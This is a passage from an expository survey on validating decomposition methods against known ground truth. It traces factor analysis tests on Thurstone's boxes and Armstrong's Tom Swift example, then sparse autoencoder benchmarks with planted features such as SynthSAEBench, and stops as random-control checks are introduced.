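
Researchers can recognise that a decomposition with good scores is unfaithful only in data whose true features they know. Psychologists have tested factor analysis on such data since about 1940, beginning with objects whose dimensions anyone can measure. The results led to a long dispute over whether the wrong answers came from the method or from how people used it.

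### Thurstone's boxes

Thurstone made up the length, width and height of 20 boxes and calculated 20 variables from them. Some variables were functions of one dimension, such as its square, logarithm or exponential. Others combined dimensions, such as the perimeter of a face. If factor analysis works, it should recover three factors that match length, width and height from the correlations among these variables alone. The factors Thurstone first extracted matched none of the dimensions, but after he rotated them to simple structure, each clearly corresponded to one dimension.

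This was real evidence for simple structure, because Thurstone could check the answer. But the test was easy, because at least nine of the 20 variables each depended on a single dimension and so directly indicated a factor.

Thurstone published a harder version in 1947. Thurstone's laboratory measured 30 real boxes, according to R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes*, a help page for the statistical software R that quotes Thurstone's account. Thurstone then calculated 26 variables from the boxes' dimensions, including products, ratios and diagonals. Only three of the variables depended on a single dimension. Thurstone again recovered length, width and height, but by rotating the factors by hand. Hand rotation could take weeks, and analysts could use what they knew about the variables at every step (Browne, 2001, *An Overview of Analytic Rotation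 in Exploratory Factor Analysis*). Because Thurstone knew the answer, the success may not have been due to the rule alone.

### Several simple structures in one data set

Computers later made it possible to rotate factors without such guidance. Between 1964 and 1971, several researchers found that the data from the 30 boxes had more than one simple structure. Browne investigated this by trying nine combinations of a rotation criterion with either correlated or uncorrelated factors, running each from 100 random starting positions.

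Varimax with uncorrelated factors gave the same wrong answer from every start. So did quartimin, a popular criterion for correlated factors. Both work best when each variable depends on one factor, but most of the box variables depend on two. Thurstone's own rule was less strict and required only one zero loading per variable. A criterion called geomin comes closer to that rule by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[\prod_{j=1}^{m}(\lambda_{ij}^2+\epsilon)\Big]^{1/m}$$

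where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the loading of variable $i$ on factor $j$, $m$ is the number of factors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. One loading near zero makes the whole product small, even if the variable's other loadings are large. In Browne's best geomin solution, the variable "height × length" had loadings of 0.64 on height, 0.64 on length and −0.01 on width.

Five of the nine combinations had several stable solutions, one of which matched the dimensions of the boxes. The searches reached that solution from 12% to 56% of the starting positions, depending on the combination. In four of the five, a wrong solution scored better than the right one. The exception was geomin with correlated factors, but nobody could have known in advance to trust that criterion over the others. The criteria that produced the same solution every time were always wrong, so consistency did not identify the right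 solution either.

In 1975, Cureton and Mulaik found a partial remedy by reweighting the variables before rotating. They used each variable's loading on the first principal component to guess whether the variable depended on one factor or several, and gave more weight to those that seemed to depend on one. With these weights, all nine combinations recovered the boxes' dimensions.

Browne then constructed a case in which the same weights made the result worse. Ten of its 12 variables each depended on one of three uncorrelated factors, and the other two depended weakly on two factors each. Ordinary varimax recovered the loadings almost exactly. The weighting scheme gave the ten single-factor variables no weight, so the other two determined the rotation and the result had no simple structure. Whether reweighting helps therefore depends on the structure the analyst is trying to find.

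### Looking for independence instead

Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005), in *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, extracted principal components from Thurstone's box data and rotated them to make the boxes' scores on them as independent as possible, without trying to simplify the loadings. The rotated components accurately recovered the dimensions of each box, and their loadings were also simple.

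This result is stronger than a match between loadings because it also gives the size of every box. But the method needs each box's values on the variables, because correlations alone can't show whether components are independent. Thurstone did not publish those values for the 30 measured boxes. Like Rohe and Zeng's varimax result, the method also assumes that the underlying dimensions are independent and not Gaussian. If long boxes also tend to be wide, length and width are not independent, and the most independent components may not be the dimensions.

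### Balls and cups of coffee

Raymond Cattell and colleagues ran similar tests in the 1960s. Cattell and Dickman analysed the physical behaviour of balls and argued that factors must be allowed to correlate. Cattell and Sullivan (1962), in *The scientific nature of factors*, applied factor analysis to cups of coffee, reasoning that people can understand a mathematical model better when they already understand what it describes.

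Cattell also compared the data from the ball problem with two artificial data sets that had no such structure, searching each for the rotation with the most loadings near zero. Searches from different starting positions agreed more closely in the ball data than in the artificial data, and the rotation they found had significantly more near-zero loadings. This comparison is useful because a rotation procedure returns a solution even when the data have no structure. But it can only show that the ball data contain some structure, and Browne's results show that searches can agree on the wrong structure.

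### Tom Swift's metal boxes

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, knew of these demonstrations and referred readers to a bibliography in Overall's 1964 note on the scientific status of factors. Armstrong thought earlier researchers had mainly asked which model best described the objects, and wanted to know whether an analyst without a theory would learn anything from the results.

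The analyst is a fictional operations researcher called Tom Swift, whose employer has received 63 solid metal boxes and wants a short way to classify them. Swift knows factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. His staff measure 11 properties of each box: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. They measure each property separately. For example, they find the volume by putting the box in a tub of water.

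Five of these properties are basic: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six follow exactly from them. Armstrong created the boxes by drawing small random whole numbers for the three dimensions, with thickness no greater than width and width no greater than length. The boxes' physical properties came from a handbook entry for nine metals, with seven boxes of each metal.

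Swift runs a principal components analysis and keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it explains more variance than a single measurement does. Swift then rotates the components, keeping them uncorrelated, and names each one after the measurements with loadings above 0.70. Three components remain:

| Swift's name | Measurements with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, edge length |
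| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

Together, the components explain 90.7% of the variance, but they do not separate the five basic properties. Thickness and width share a component, as do density and cost per pound. Armstrong was not impressed by the 90.7%, since a simple model with five variables explains all of the variance.

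Keeping a fourth component gives a much better result. It separates thickness from width, which the first three components had merged, so thickness, width and length now have a component each. Density and cost per pound still share one. The fourth component has an eigenvalue of 0.55, so it adds only 5 percentage points to the explained variance. Swift has no reason to prefer this version, because the usual rule is to stop at three. Keeping a fifth component does not help, because no measurement has a high loading on it.

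Swift then adds nine properties, including hardness, melting point, reflectivity and molecular weight. The analysis of all 20 measurements produces five components that explain almost 90% of the variance. Swift names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Thickness and width again share a component, and so do density and cost per pound. The additional measurements make the dimensions of the boxes harder to find.

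Armstrong also warns against treating a strong correlation as a law. Surface area and volume have a correlation of 0.969 in these boxes, so Swift might decide that they measure the same thing. But a thin sheet of metal can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume.

Armstrong concludes that Swift cannot judge any of these results without a theory stated in advance. An analyst who had predicted five basic properties could have treated the four-component result as fairly good support for the theory. Analysts should therefore decide beforehand how many factors they expect, what kind, whether the factors correlate, and whether the measurements need transforming.

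### The reply to Armstrong

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, argue that Armstrong had demonstrated the effects of bad technique, not a general weakness of factor analysis. They also point out that psychologists were still making many of the same choices. They find six faults:

- Swift used principal components, which summarise all the variance, instead of factor analysis, which separates what the measurements share from what is peculiar to each.
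- Swift kept only components with eigenvalues above 1, a rule that often gives the wrong number.
- Swift required uncorrelated components, although the boxes' dimensions were correlated.
- Swift ignored loadings below 0.70, a cutoff with no particular justification.
- Cost per pound was the only measurement of its factor, and a factor that affects one measurement cannot explain any correlations.
- Many measurements were products of the dimensions, but factor analysis assumes weighted sums.

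The correlations in the third fault come from the rule that width cannot be less than thickness, or length less than width. Preacher and MacCallum simulated 10,000 boxes with Armstrong's procedure and found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length. Thurstone had allowed for correlated factors in the original box problem, reasoning that a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide.

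Armstrong's data were no longer available, so they used a correlation matrix that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had generated in a similar way. They first repeated Swift's analysis on it and obtained nearly the same three components. They then did a factor analysis and chose the number of factors by two other methods. One looks for the last large drop in the eigenvalues, which here were 6.85, 1.65, 1.08, 0.52 and 0.09 for the first five factors. The other, parallel analysis, keeps factors whose eigenvalues are higher than random data would produce. Both gave four factors. Preacher and MacCallum rotated these with quartimin, which lets factors correlate, and obtained the following loadings, among others:

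| Measurement | Thickness factor | Width factor | Length factor | Density and cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Width | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Length | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Cross-sectional area | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Volume | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Density | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
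| Cost per pound | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate. Each of the three dimensions now has its own factor. Cross-sectional area, which is width times length, correctly depends only on the width and length factors.

### Which faults mattered

The re-analysis changed several things at once, but Preacher and MacCallum's other results help separate the effects of these changes. When they kept four components and otherwise followed Swift's method, thickness, width and length had loadings of 0.96, 0.89 and 0.99 on separate components. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping a fourth component, as Armstrong had also found. Switching to factor analysis with correlated factors then removed some false connections. For example, the loading of cross-sectional area on thickness fell from 0.34 to zero.

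Density and cost per pound still share a factor, more because of the data than the analysis. Gold is both the densest of the nine metals and by far the most expensive, which probably explains why the two properties are so closely related in these boxes. The obvious remedies are to include dense, cheap metals or light, cheap ones in different proportions, and to add other measurements that depend on price.

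Nonlinearity is also a fault in the data. Adding one unit of length increases a box's volume by 1 if its cross-section is 1 by 1, and by 16 if its cross-section is 4 by 4, so no single loading can describe the effect of length on volume. In the table, volume seems to depend mainly on thickness, although its formula treats all three dimensions equally. When Preacher and MacCallum tried a fifth factor, it loaded weakly on volume, weight, surface area and cross-sectional area, all of which involve products. They rejected this factor, which probably reflected the curvature that the linear model had missed.

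Taking logarithms would solve the problem for volume, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but not for surface area, which is a sum of products. Nonlinearity does not always prevent factor analysis from recovering the underlying variables, however, since Thurstone recovered the dimensions from nonlinear measurements. Browne attributes the later failures on the 30 boxes to variables that depend on several factors, because linear data with that property cause the same trouble.

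Preacher and MacCallum are right that Armstrong's result does not discredit factor analysis in general. But even their improved analysis found only four factors for five basic properties, and Swift could not have told from the output that one factor combined two of them. They also rejected a fifth factor partly by judging how easily they could interpret the results. That was sensible, but they already knew what the boxes were.

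Their other example shows how much harder this is with real data. They analysed 24 mental tests taken by 145 schoolchildren and found that Swift's rule gave five components, while the better methods gave four factors. They prefer the four because the loadings are simpler and resemble those in earlier studies. These are reasonable arguments, but nobody can measure the children's abilities directly to confirm that four is right.

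### From single examples to simulation

The box, ball and coffee problems were each a single demonstration. Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969), in *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, wanted to vary the conditions and see when factor analysis stopped working. They generated 54 correlation matrices for sets of 20 variables, using the formula

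$$R = A_1A_1' + A_2A_2' + A_3A_3'$$

$A_1$ contains the loadings of the major factors, which the researcher wants to find. $A_2$ contains those of 180 minor factors, which are small influences that affect several variables, and $A_3$ contains the influences unique to each variable. The standard factor model includes all of these except the minor factors. Tucker and colleagues added them because real measurements probably depend on many small things that nobody intended to measure.

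They varied the number of major factors (three or seven), how much of each variable's variance those factors explained, and whether the rest came from minor factors, influences unique to that variable, or both. The matrices contained no sampling error, so data from more people would not have improved the results.

The study measured recovery by rotating the estimated and true loadings to match as closely as possible, then calculating the squared cosine between each matching pair of columns. In the hardest conditions, seven major factors explained only 20–40% of each variable's variance. When the rest came entirely from influences specific to individual variables, even the worst-matched pair had an average score of 0.94. That score fell to 0.33 when the rest was split equally between these influences and minor factors, and to below 0.01 when it came from minor factors alone. The best-matched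 pair still scored 0.99 in this last case, so the analysis had recovered part of the structure while almost entirely missing another part.

Extracting 12 factors instead of seven raised the lowest score from below 0.01 to 0.56. But Tucker and colleagues used the true loadings to find the best match, and they doubted that an ordinary rotation could separate the major factors from the extra ones. The eigenvalue rule gave six factors in some conditions with seven major factors, and also in one condition with three.

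Tucker and colleagues graded the overall results from A+ to D. Results were better when there were fewer major factors, when those factors explained more of the variance, and when there were no minor factors. They concluded that good analysis cannot make up for a badly designed study.

A known-answer test can also overstate how well a method works if the test data fit the method's assumptions. Recovery was nearly perfect without minor factors, when the data came from the same model that factor analysis assumes. Adding many small influences that the model leaves out made some of the major factors unrecoverable. Tucker and colleagues acknowledged that their simulations could not show how closely real data resemble any of these conditions. A researcher who relies on such a test therefore needs to include the complications that real data are likely to have and check how quickly recovery worsens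 as they increase.

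## Testing sparse autoencoders on planted features

Researchers can test an SAE much as Tucker and colleagues tested factor analysis, by generating data from known causes. They invent a set of true features, build artificial activations from them, and train an SAE on the activations alone. Since they know every feature and the inputs on which it occurred, they can measure directly how well the SAE recovers the features and compare the result with explained variance and L0.

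### Building the data

The simplest tests give each feature a random direction and let it occur independently of the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic generator, which works in five steps:

1. Draw a random direction of length 1 for each feature.
2. Give each feature a firing rate. The rates follow a power law, so that a few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language.
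3. Decide which features occur on each input. To make features correlate, draw one number per feature from correlated bell curves, and switch the feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. For example, a threshold of 1.64 gives a firing rate of 5%.
4. Impose a hierarchy by switching off any feature whose parent is off. This lowers the firing rates, so the generator raises them beforehand. A child that should occur on 5% of inputs, under a parent that occurs on 20%, starts with a rate of 25%.
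5. Draw a strength for each feature that is on, multiply its direction by that strength, and add up the results.

The sum, plus a constant, is one activation. Each step involves a guess about real networks, such as how unequal the rates are or how often features occur together.

### Measuring recovery

The simplest measure is the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any latent's direction. Researchers then average these values or count how many exceed a cutoff. This measure is weak because one latent can be the best match for several features. Suppose an SAE has two latents for two perpendicular features, with one latent pointing halfway between the features and the other perpendicular to both. Each feature then has a best match of 0.71, although neither has its own latent.

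The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by pairing latents with features one to one. For $N$ features with directions $f_i$ and $L$ latents with directions $d_j$, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(f_i, d_j)|$$

where $M$ is the pairing with the highest total. In the example, one feature gets the mixed latent and the other gets the unrelated one, so the MCC is only 0.35. The MCC ignores sign, however, so it also rewards a latent that points exactly the wrong way.

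Both measures need to be compared with chance. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given feature. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 reaches only about 0.13. An average of 0.4 would therefore be barely better than chance in the first case but a sign of real learning in the second.

Neither measure depends on when the latents fire. To test whether they fire at the right times, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the closest direction and calculate precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct), recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires), and F1, which combines the two. They average F1 over latents, so features that no latent matches do not lower it. If ten latents all tracked the same feature perfectly, the average F1 would be 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso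 therefore also report uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents, which would be 0.1 in this example. F1 also ignores how strongly a latent fires, so a latent can have a perfect F1 and still fire at the wrong strengths.

Measures of direction and measures of firing can favour different SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data. MCC, which measures direction, stayed high at high L0, while F1, which measures firing, fell beyond a certain L0 in most architectures.

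### High scores with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs under conditions that should have been favourable. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features were active independently, about 20 at a time, with strengths close to 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and roughly how many were active at once. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

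The test used two sets of firing rates. In the first, every feature occurred on one input in 160. In the second, which is closer to what researchers see in language models, the rates ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000.

| Architecture | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, uneven rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
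| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With uneven rates, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. With equal rates, the three failing architectures still explained about 67%.

### Why rare features barely affect the score

When some features occurred more often than others, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. This is because the features all have similar strengths, so each contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it occurs.

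The rates in this experiment were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$. The commonest 9% of features therefore have rates above $10^{-1.587}$, and their share of all firings is

$$\frac{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-1.587}}{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-5.5}} \approx 0.59$$

The most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of firings, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. The feature in the middle of the range occurs on about one input in 2,200 and contributes about 0.002% of the variance. An SAE could miss that feature and a thousand rarer ones with no visible change in its score.

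The recovered features can't account for all the variance explained by the three weaker architectures. Perfectly reconstructing the most common 9% of features would explain about 59% of the variance, but these SAEs explained 71%. At least part of the difference must come from latents that match no true feature.

### Why equal rates do not solve the problem

When features occur at equal rates, each contributes the same share of the variance, so rarity cannot explain the failure in that case. A more likely reason is that many sets of 20 directions, chosen from 3,200, can approximate an activation with only 100 dimensions.

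A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Any fixed set of 20 random directions would capture about 20% of an activation's variance. But an SAE can choose a different 20 for each input. A random direction has a cosine similarity of around 0.1 with a given activation, positive or negative, while the best 20 of 3,200 average about 0.28. Added together, these 20 directions extend 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the activation. Their remaining parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a squared length of about 20 × (1 − 0.28²) = 18.4. With the best overall scale, the sum captures

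$$\frac{5.6^2}{5.6^2 + 18.4} \approx 0.63$$

of the variance. A dictionary of random directions could thus explain about 63% with no training except the choice of one constant, which is close to the 67% that the trained SAEs achieved.

The true dictionary would not do much better with the same simple encoder. Features that are present give readings of about 1, while absent features give readings that average 0 but have a typical error of almost 0.5, because their directions overlap with those of the 20 present features. With 3,180 absent features, about 13 of the 20 highest readings will belong to them, and the true dictionary would explain about 68% of the variance. A trained encoder might improve on these figures, but finding the true directions improves reconstruction only a little.

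TopK still found the planted features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average. That is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. TopK's success may also depend on how many latents are allowed to be active. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes another artificial dictionary on which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 latents active, but only 24.2% with 30 and 23.4% with 50.

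### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

SynthSAEBench includes correlation and hierarchy among features, which Korznikov and colleagues left out. Its standard data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active per input. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each parent has four children, only one of which can be active at a time, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger.

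The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents. Ideally, the latents will match the most common features. This is reasonable to expect in theory, because Peng and colleagues proved that, on well-behaved data, a sparse dictionary smaller than the true set of features approximately recovers the most common ones, and recovers more of them as it grows. In practice, a dictionary that is too small also makes hedging more likely.

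Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at values of L0 from 15 to 45, with five runs of each. The Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. The matching pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1.

Even the Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the true labels to train a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these probes averaged an F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information for a linear method to detect the features far more accurately than the SAEs did.

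The comparison is slightly uneven. The probes had labels, and each had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1, while the SAE's latents counted as firing whenever they were above zero. The gap of about 0.09 therefore partly reflects the advantage of having labels. However, the SAE's average leaves out any feature that no latent matched, while the probes' average includes all 4,096 features, so 0.88 may overstate how well the SAE covers the features.

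Changing L0 did not close the gap. At a higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but also fired more often when those features were absent.

### How matching pursuit exploits overlap

A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It starts with the whole activation, finds the latent whose direction fits it best, and subtracts that latent's contribution. It then repeats the process on what is left, the residual $r_t$:

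$$l_t = \arg\max_l \; d_l \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{l_t}$$

After $k$ steps, the reconstruction is the sum of everything the encoder has subtracted. Subtracting in steps should help when features overlap, because removing a strong feature also removes the false readings it causes along other directions. An ordinary encoder measures all directions at once, so it can't make these corrections.

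However, each step picks whichever direction best fits the residual, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. In a crowded space, some direction will fit almost any residual fairly well. The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of an arbitrary residual's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. If every step did as well as the first, 25 steps would remove about 70% in 256 dimensions and 20% in 1,536, without using any true features.

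Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results fit this explanation. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features otherwise the same, and trained every SAE at an L0 of 25. As the features became more crowded, explained variance fell for all the other architectures but rose for matching pursuit, while matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

This is evidence against the idea that SAEs mainly need better encoders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a more powerful search for codes helps when the dictionary is right. But while the dictionary is still being learned, the same search can reconstruct inputs well even with a wrong dictionary, which weakens the training signal that would correct it.

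Increasing the correlation between features had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance for nearly all the architectures and slightly lowering their F1.

### Truth planted in networks

Artificial activations come from a formula, so no network computes anything with them. Researchers can use them to test whether latents have the right directions and fire at the right times, but not whether a decomposition is faithful. To test faithfulness, they need a working network whose parts they know.

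One way to get such a network is to write it as a program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The programmer chose every variable, so the correct account of the computation is fully known. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used Tracr to compile four networks for tasks such as reversing or sorting a list of up to six items. An SAE-based method then ranked every attention component that took part in the computation above every one that did not. However, identifying which components matter is easier than identifying what variables they represent. Compiled networks are also unusually tidy, because the compiler gives variables their own directions instead of putting them in superposition.

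InterpBench, a set of semi-synthetic transformers released in 2024, uses more realistic networks. Gupta and colleagues trained each network by gradient descent to carry out a known computation in chosen components, so its weights resemble those of an ordinary network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench was designed for finding circuits and does not directly apply to SAEs. InterpBench specifies what each chosen component does but does not provide a complete list of feature directions.

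Board games provide a partial list of the features an SAE should find, because a network trained to predict moves in chess or Othello has to track the position, and researchers can calculate the true position at every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) compared SAEs by how well their latents matched properties of the board, such as whether a knight is on F3. Also in 2024, Robert Huben reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in a network trained on Othello.

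A low count like this may mean that the SAE missed the network's features, or that the network represents the board differently from the researcher. Early work on Othello networks tested for black and white pieces and seemed to need nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well when trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. An SAE that perfectly recovered these player-relative features would have scored badly if tested for black and white pieces.

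The same problem affects lists of linguistic concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on sentence representations and defined the correct concepts as pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "see" as the verb. Ordinary TopK SAEs and SAEs trained with the concept labels both reconstructed the representations well, but the ordinary SAEs' latents matched the concepts less closely. However, this does not show that the labelled concepts are the ones the network uses.

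Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, came closest to planting features in a language model. They trained a small transformer on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer to be active on any token. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the layer's output, in proportion to its activity. The output is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known directions, none with negative strength, which is the structure an SAE assumes. The neurons also seem meaningful. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict when the neuron would fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a conventional network of similar quality.

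They then trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer, with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. Its reconstruction error was only about 4%, but the neurons' directions had an average cosine similarity of just 0.46 with their closest latents. Random directions would give about 0.24 in the layer's 256 dimensions, so the latents matched the neurons better than chance but still poorly. Allowing 4 or 16 active latents did not raise the average above 0.47, and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions did worse.

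This is stronger evidence than a test on artificial activations, because the firing rates, correlations and strengths came from a network trained on real text. The average gives every neuron equal weight, including the roughly 3.5% that almost never fire and that no method could recover, but those neurons could lower it by only a few hundredths.

A transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, did better. Its average was 0.71, with about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. The paper's explanation is that an SAE can use any set of directions that adds up to the output, while a transcoder must also determine from the input which directions to use. However, the test favours the transcoder because it has nearly the same structure as the layer it imitates. Its lead persisted when the transcoder and the layer had different sparsity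 rules, but in every case both consisted of sparse units that read the input and add a direction to the output. An ordinary language model's layers are not sparse in this way, so the transcoder's advantage may be smaller there.

### Whether planted data are the easy case

Artificial activations may not resemble real ones. To generate them, researchers assume that every feature is a single direction and choose values that nobody can measure in a language model, such as the number of features, how strongly they correlate and how many belong to hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limitations and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in the artificial data.

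They reply that the benchmark is a minimum requirement. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. If they fail on data for which this is exactly true, there is little reason to expect them to succeed where it is only approximately true. The failures also can't be blamed on the linear representation hypothesis being false, because it holds for this data by construction. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that adding realistic correlations would only have made their test harder.

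The reply works only if the artificial data are easier in every respect that matters, and Korznikov and colleagues' data may not be. The overlap between features depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features per dimension, which they set to 32 because researchers often train SAEs with 32 latents per dimension. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. In SynthSAEBench the figure is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The 100-dimensional test also has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench.

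The recovery rates of 7–9% are therefore good evidence that explained variance can be high when recovery is low, but we can't infer much from them about how many features SAEs recover in real models. The shortfall on SynthSAEBench is more worrying, because its crowding is more realistic and linear probes easily detect the features.

Unknown settings cause more trouble when researchers compare methods, since a change in the data can reverse the result. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) demonstrated this with 16 features in 8 dimensions and two features active at a time. It compared SAEs trained on two versions of the same activations, one of which stretched some directions up to 100 times more than others. When the features were random directions in the unstretched space, the SAEs' average match with them was 0.84 for the unstretched version and 0.50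 for the stretched one. When the features were generated in the stretched space instead, the average was 0.48 for the unstretched version and 0.84 for the stretched one. The two versions contain the same information, so the best choice depended entirely on which space the features were sparse in, and nobody knows that for a language model.

A method can also do well because its settings happen to match the data. The survey of SAEs reports that an algorithm which fixes the latents' firing rates in advance recovered 100% of the features when its range of rates included the true rate, and 3.9% when it did not.

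The remedy, which Tucker and colleagues also used, is to vary the conditions and see which conclusions still hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best recovery, and matching pursuit still had the best reconstruction. But when the strength of each feature varied greatly from input to input, the ranking changed, and the old ReLU SAE with its L1 penalty had the best MCC.

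### How far rankings carry over to real models

Several results on SynthSAEBench agree with results on language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs do badly on it despite good reconstruction. In both settings, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well, and supervised probes beat SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that conclusions from their benchmark transfer to language models.

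The agreement is encouraging but indirect. Nobody can measure recovery in a language model, so the comparison is between true recovery on artificial data and benchmark scores on real data, which may not measure the same thing. Chanin tested whether true recovery agrees with scores on sparse probing, the SAEBench task of predicting a concept from a few latents. On artificial data, sparse probing and MCC mostly ranked SAEs similarly, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9 on tasks about features that the SAE was large enough to represent. But the probing scores did little to separate good SAEs from one another. When the probe could use 16 latents, it predicted single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, while the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

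Other rankings have not carried over, even between artificial tests. In Korznikov and colleagues' own runs on SynthSAEBench data, the Matryoshka SAE had the lowest recovery of the four architectures they compared, below BatchTopK, which is the reverse of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding:

| Architecture, with 20 latents active | Explained variance | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
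| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The two groups measured recovery and trained their SAEs differently. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how their Matryoshka SAEs revive latents that have stopped firing, which noticeably improved the results. A poor result may therefore reflect the training method rather than the architecture. In the table, explained variance ranks the four architectures in the same order as recovery does. So reconstruction is not always misleading, but it was for matching pursuit, and a researcher without the true features could not tell the two cases apart.

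TopK's large lead in the 100-dimensional test did not appear on Gemma-2-2B either. There, versions of the TopK SAE with partly random, frozen weights scored nearly as well as the fully trained one on the standard benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the lead was an artefact of the simplified data. Alternatively, TopK may recover more features in Gemma, but the benchmarks fail to detect this.

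Planted features are more useful for finding faults in SAE methods than for choosing the best one. If a method misses most of the features in several varied tests, researchers need a good explanation for the failures before they rely on it. A narrow lead in one test is weak evidence about which SAE to use on a language model.

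## Random controls and repeated training runs

Researchers without a list of a model's true features can still compare an SAE's scores with those of a decomposition that has learned little or nothing. They can also retrain the SAE from a different random start and see whether the same latents reappear. Factor analysts have long used versions of both checks.

### Both checks in factor analysis

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to decide how many factors to keep. The analyst generates random data many times for the same number of people and tests, with no real correlations, and calculates the eigenvalues each time. The analyst keeps the first real factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the average first eigenvalue in the random data. The analyst then compares the second real eigenvalue with the average second random one, and so on until a real eigenvalue is not larger.

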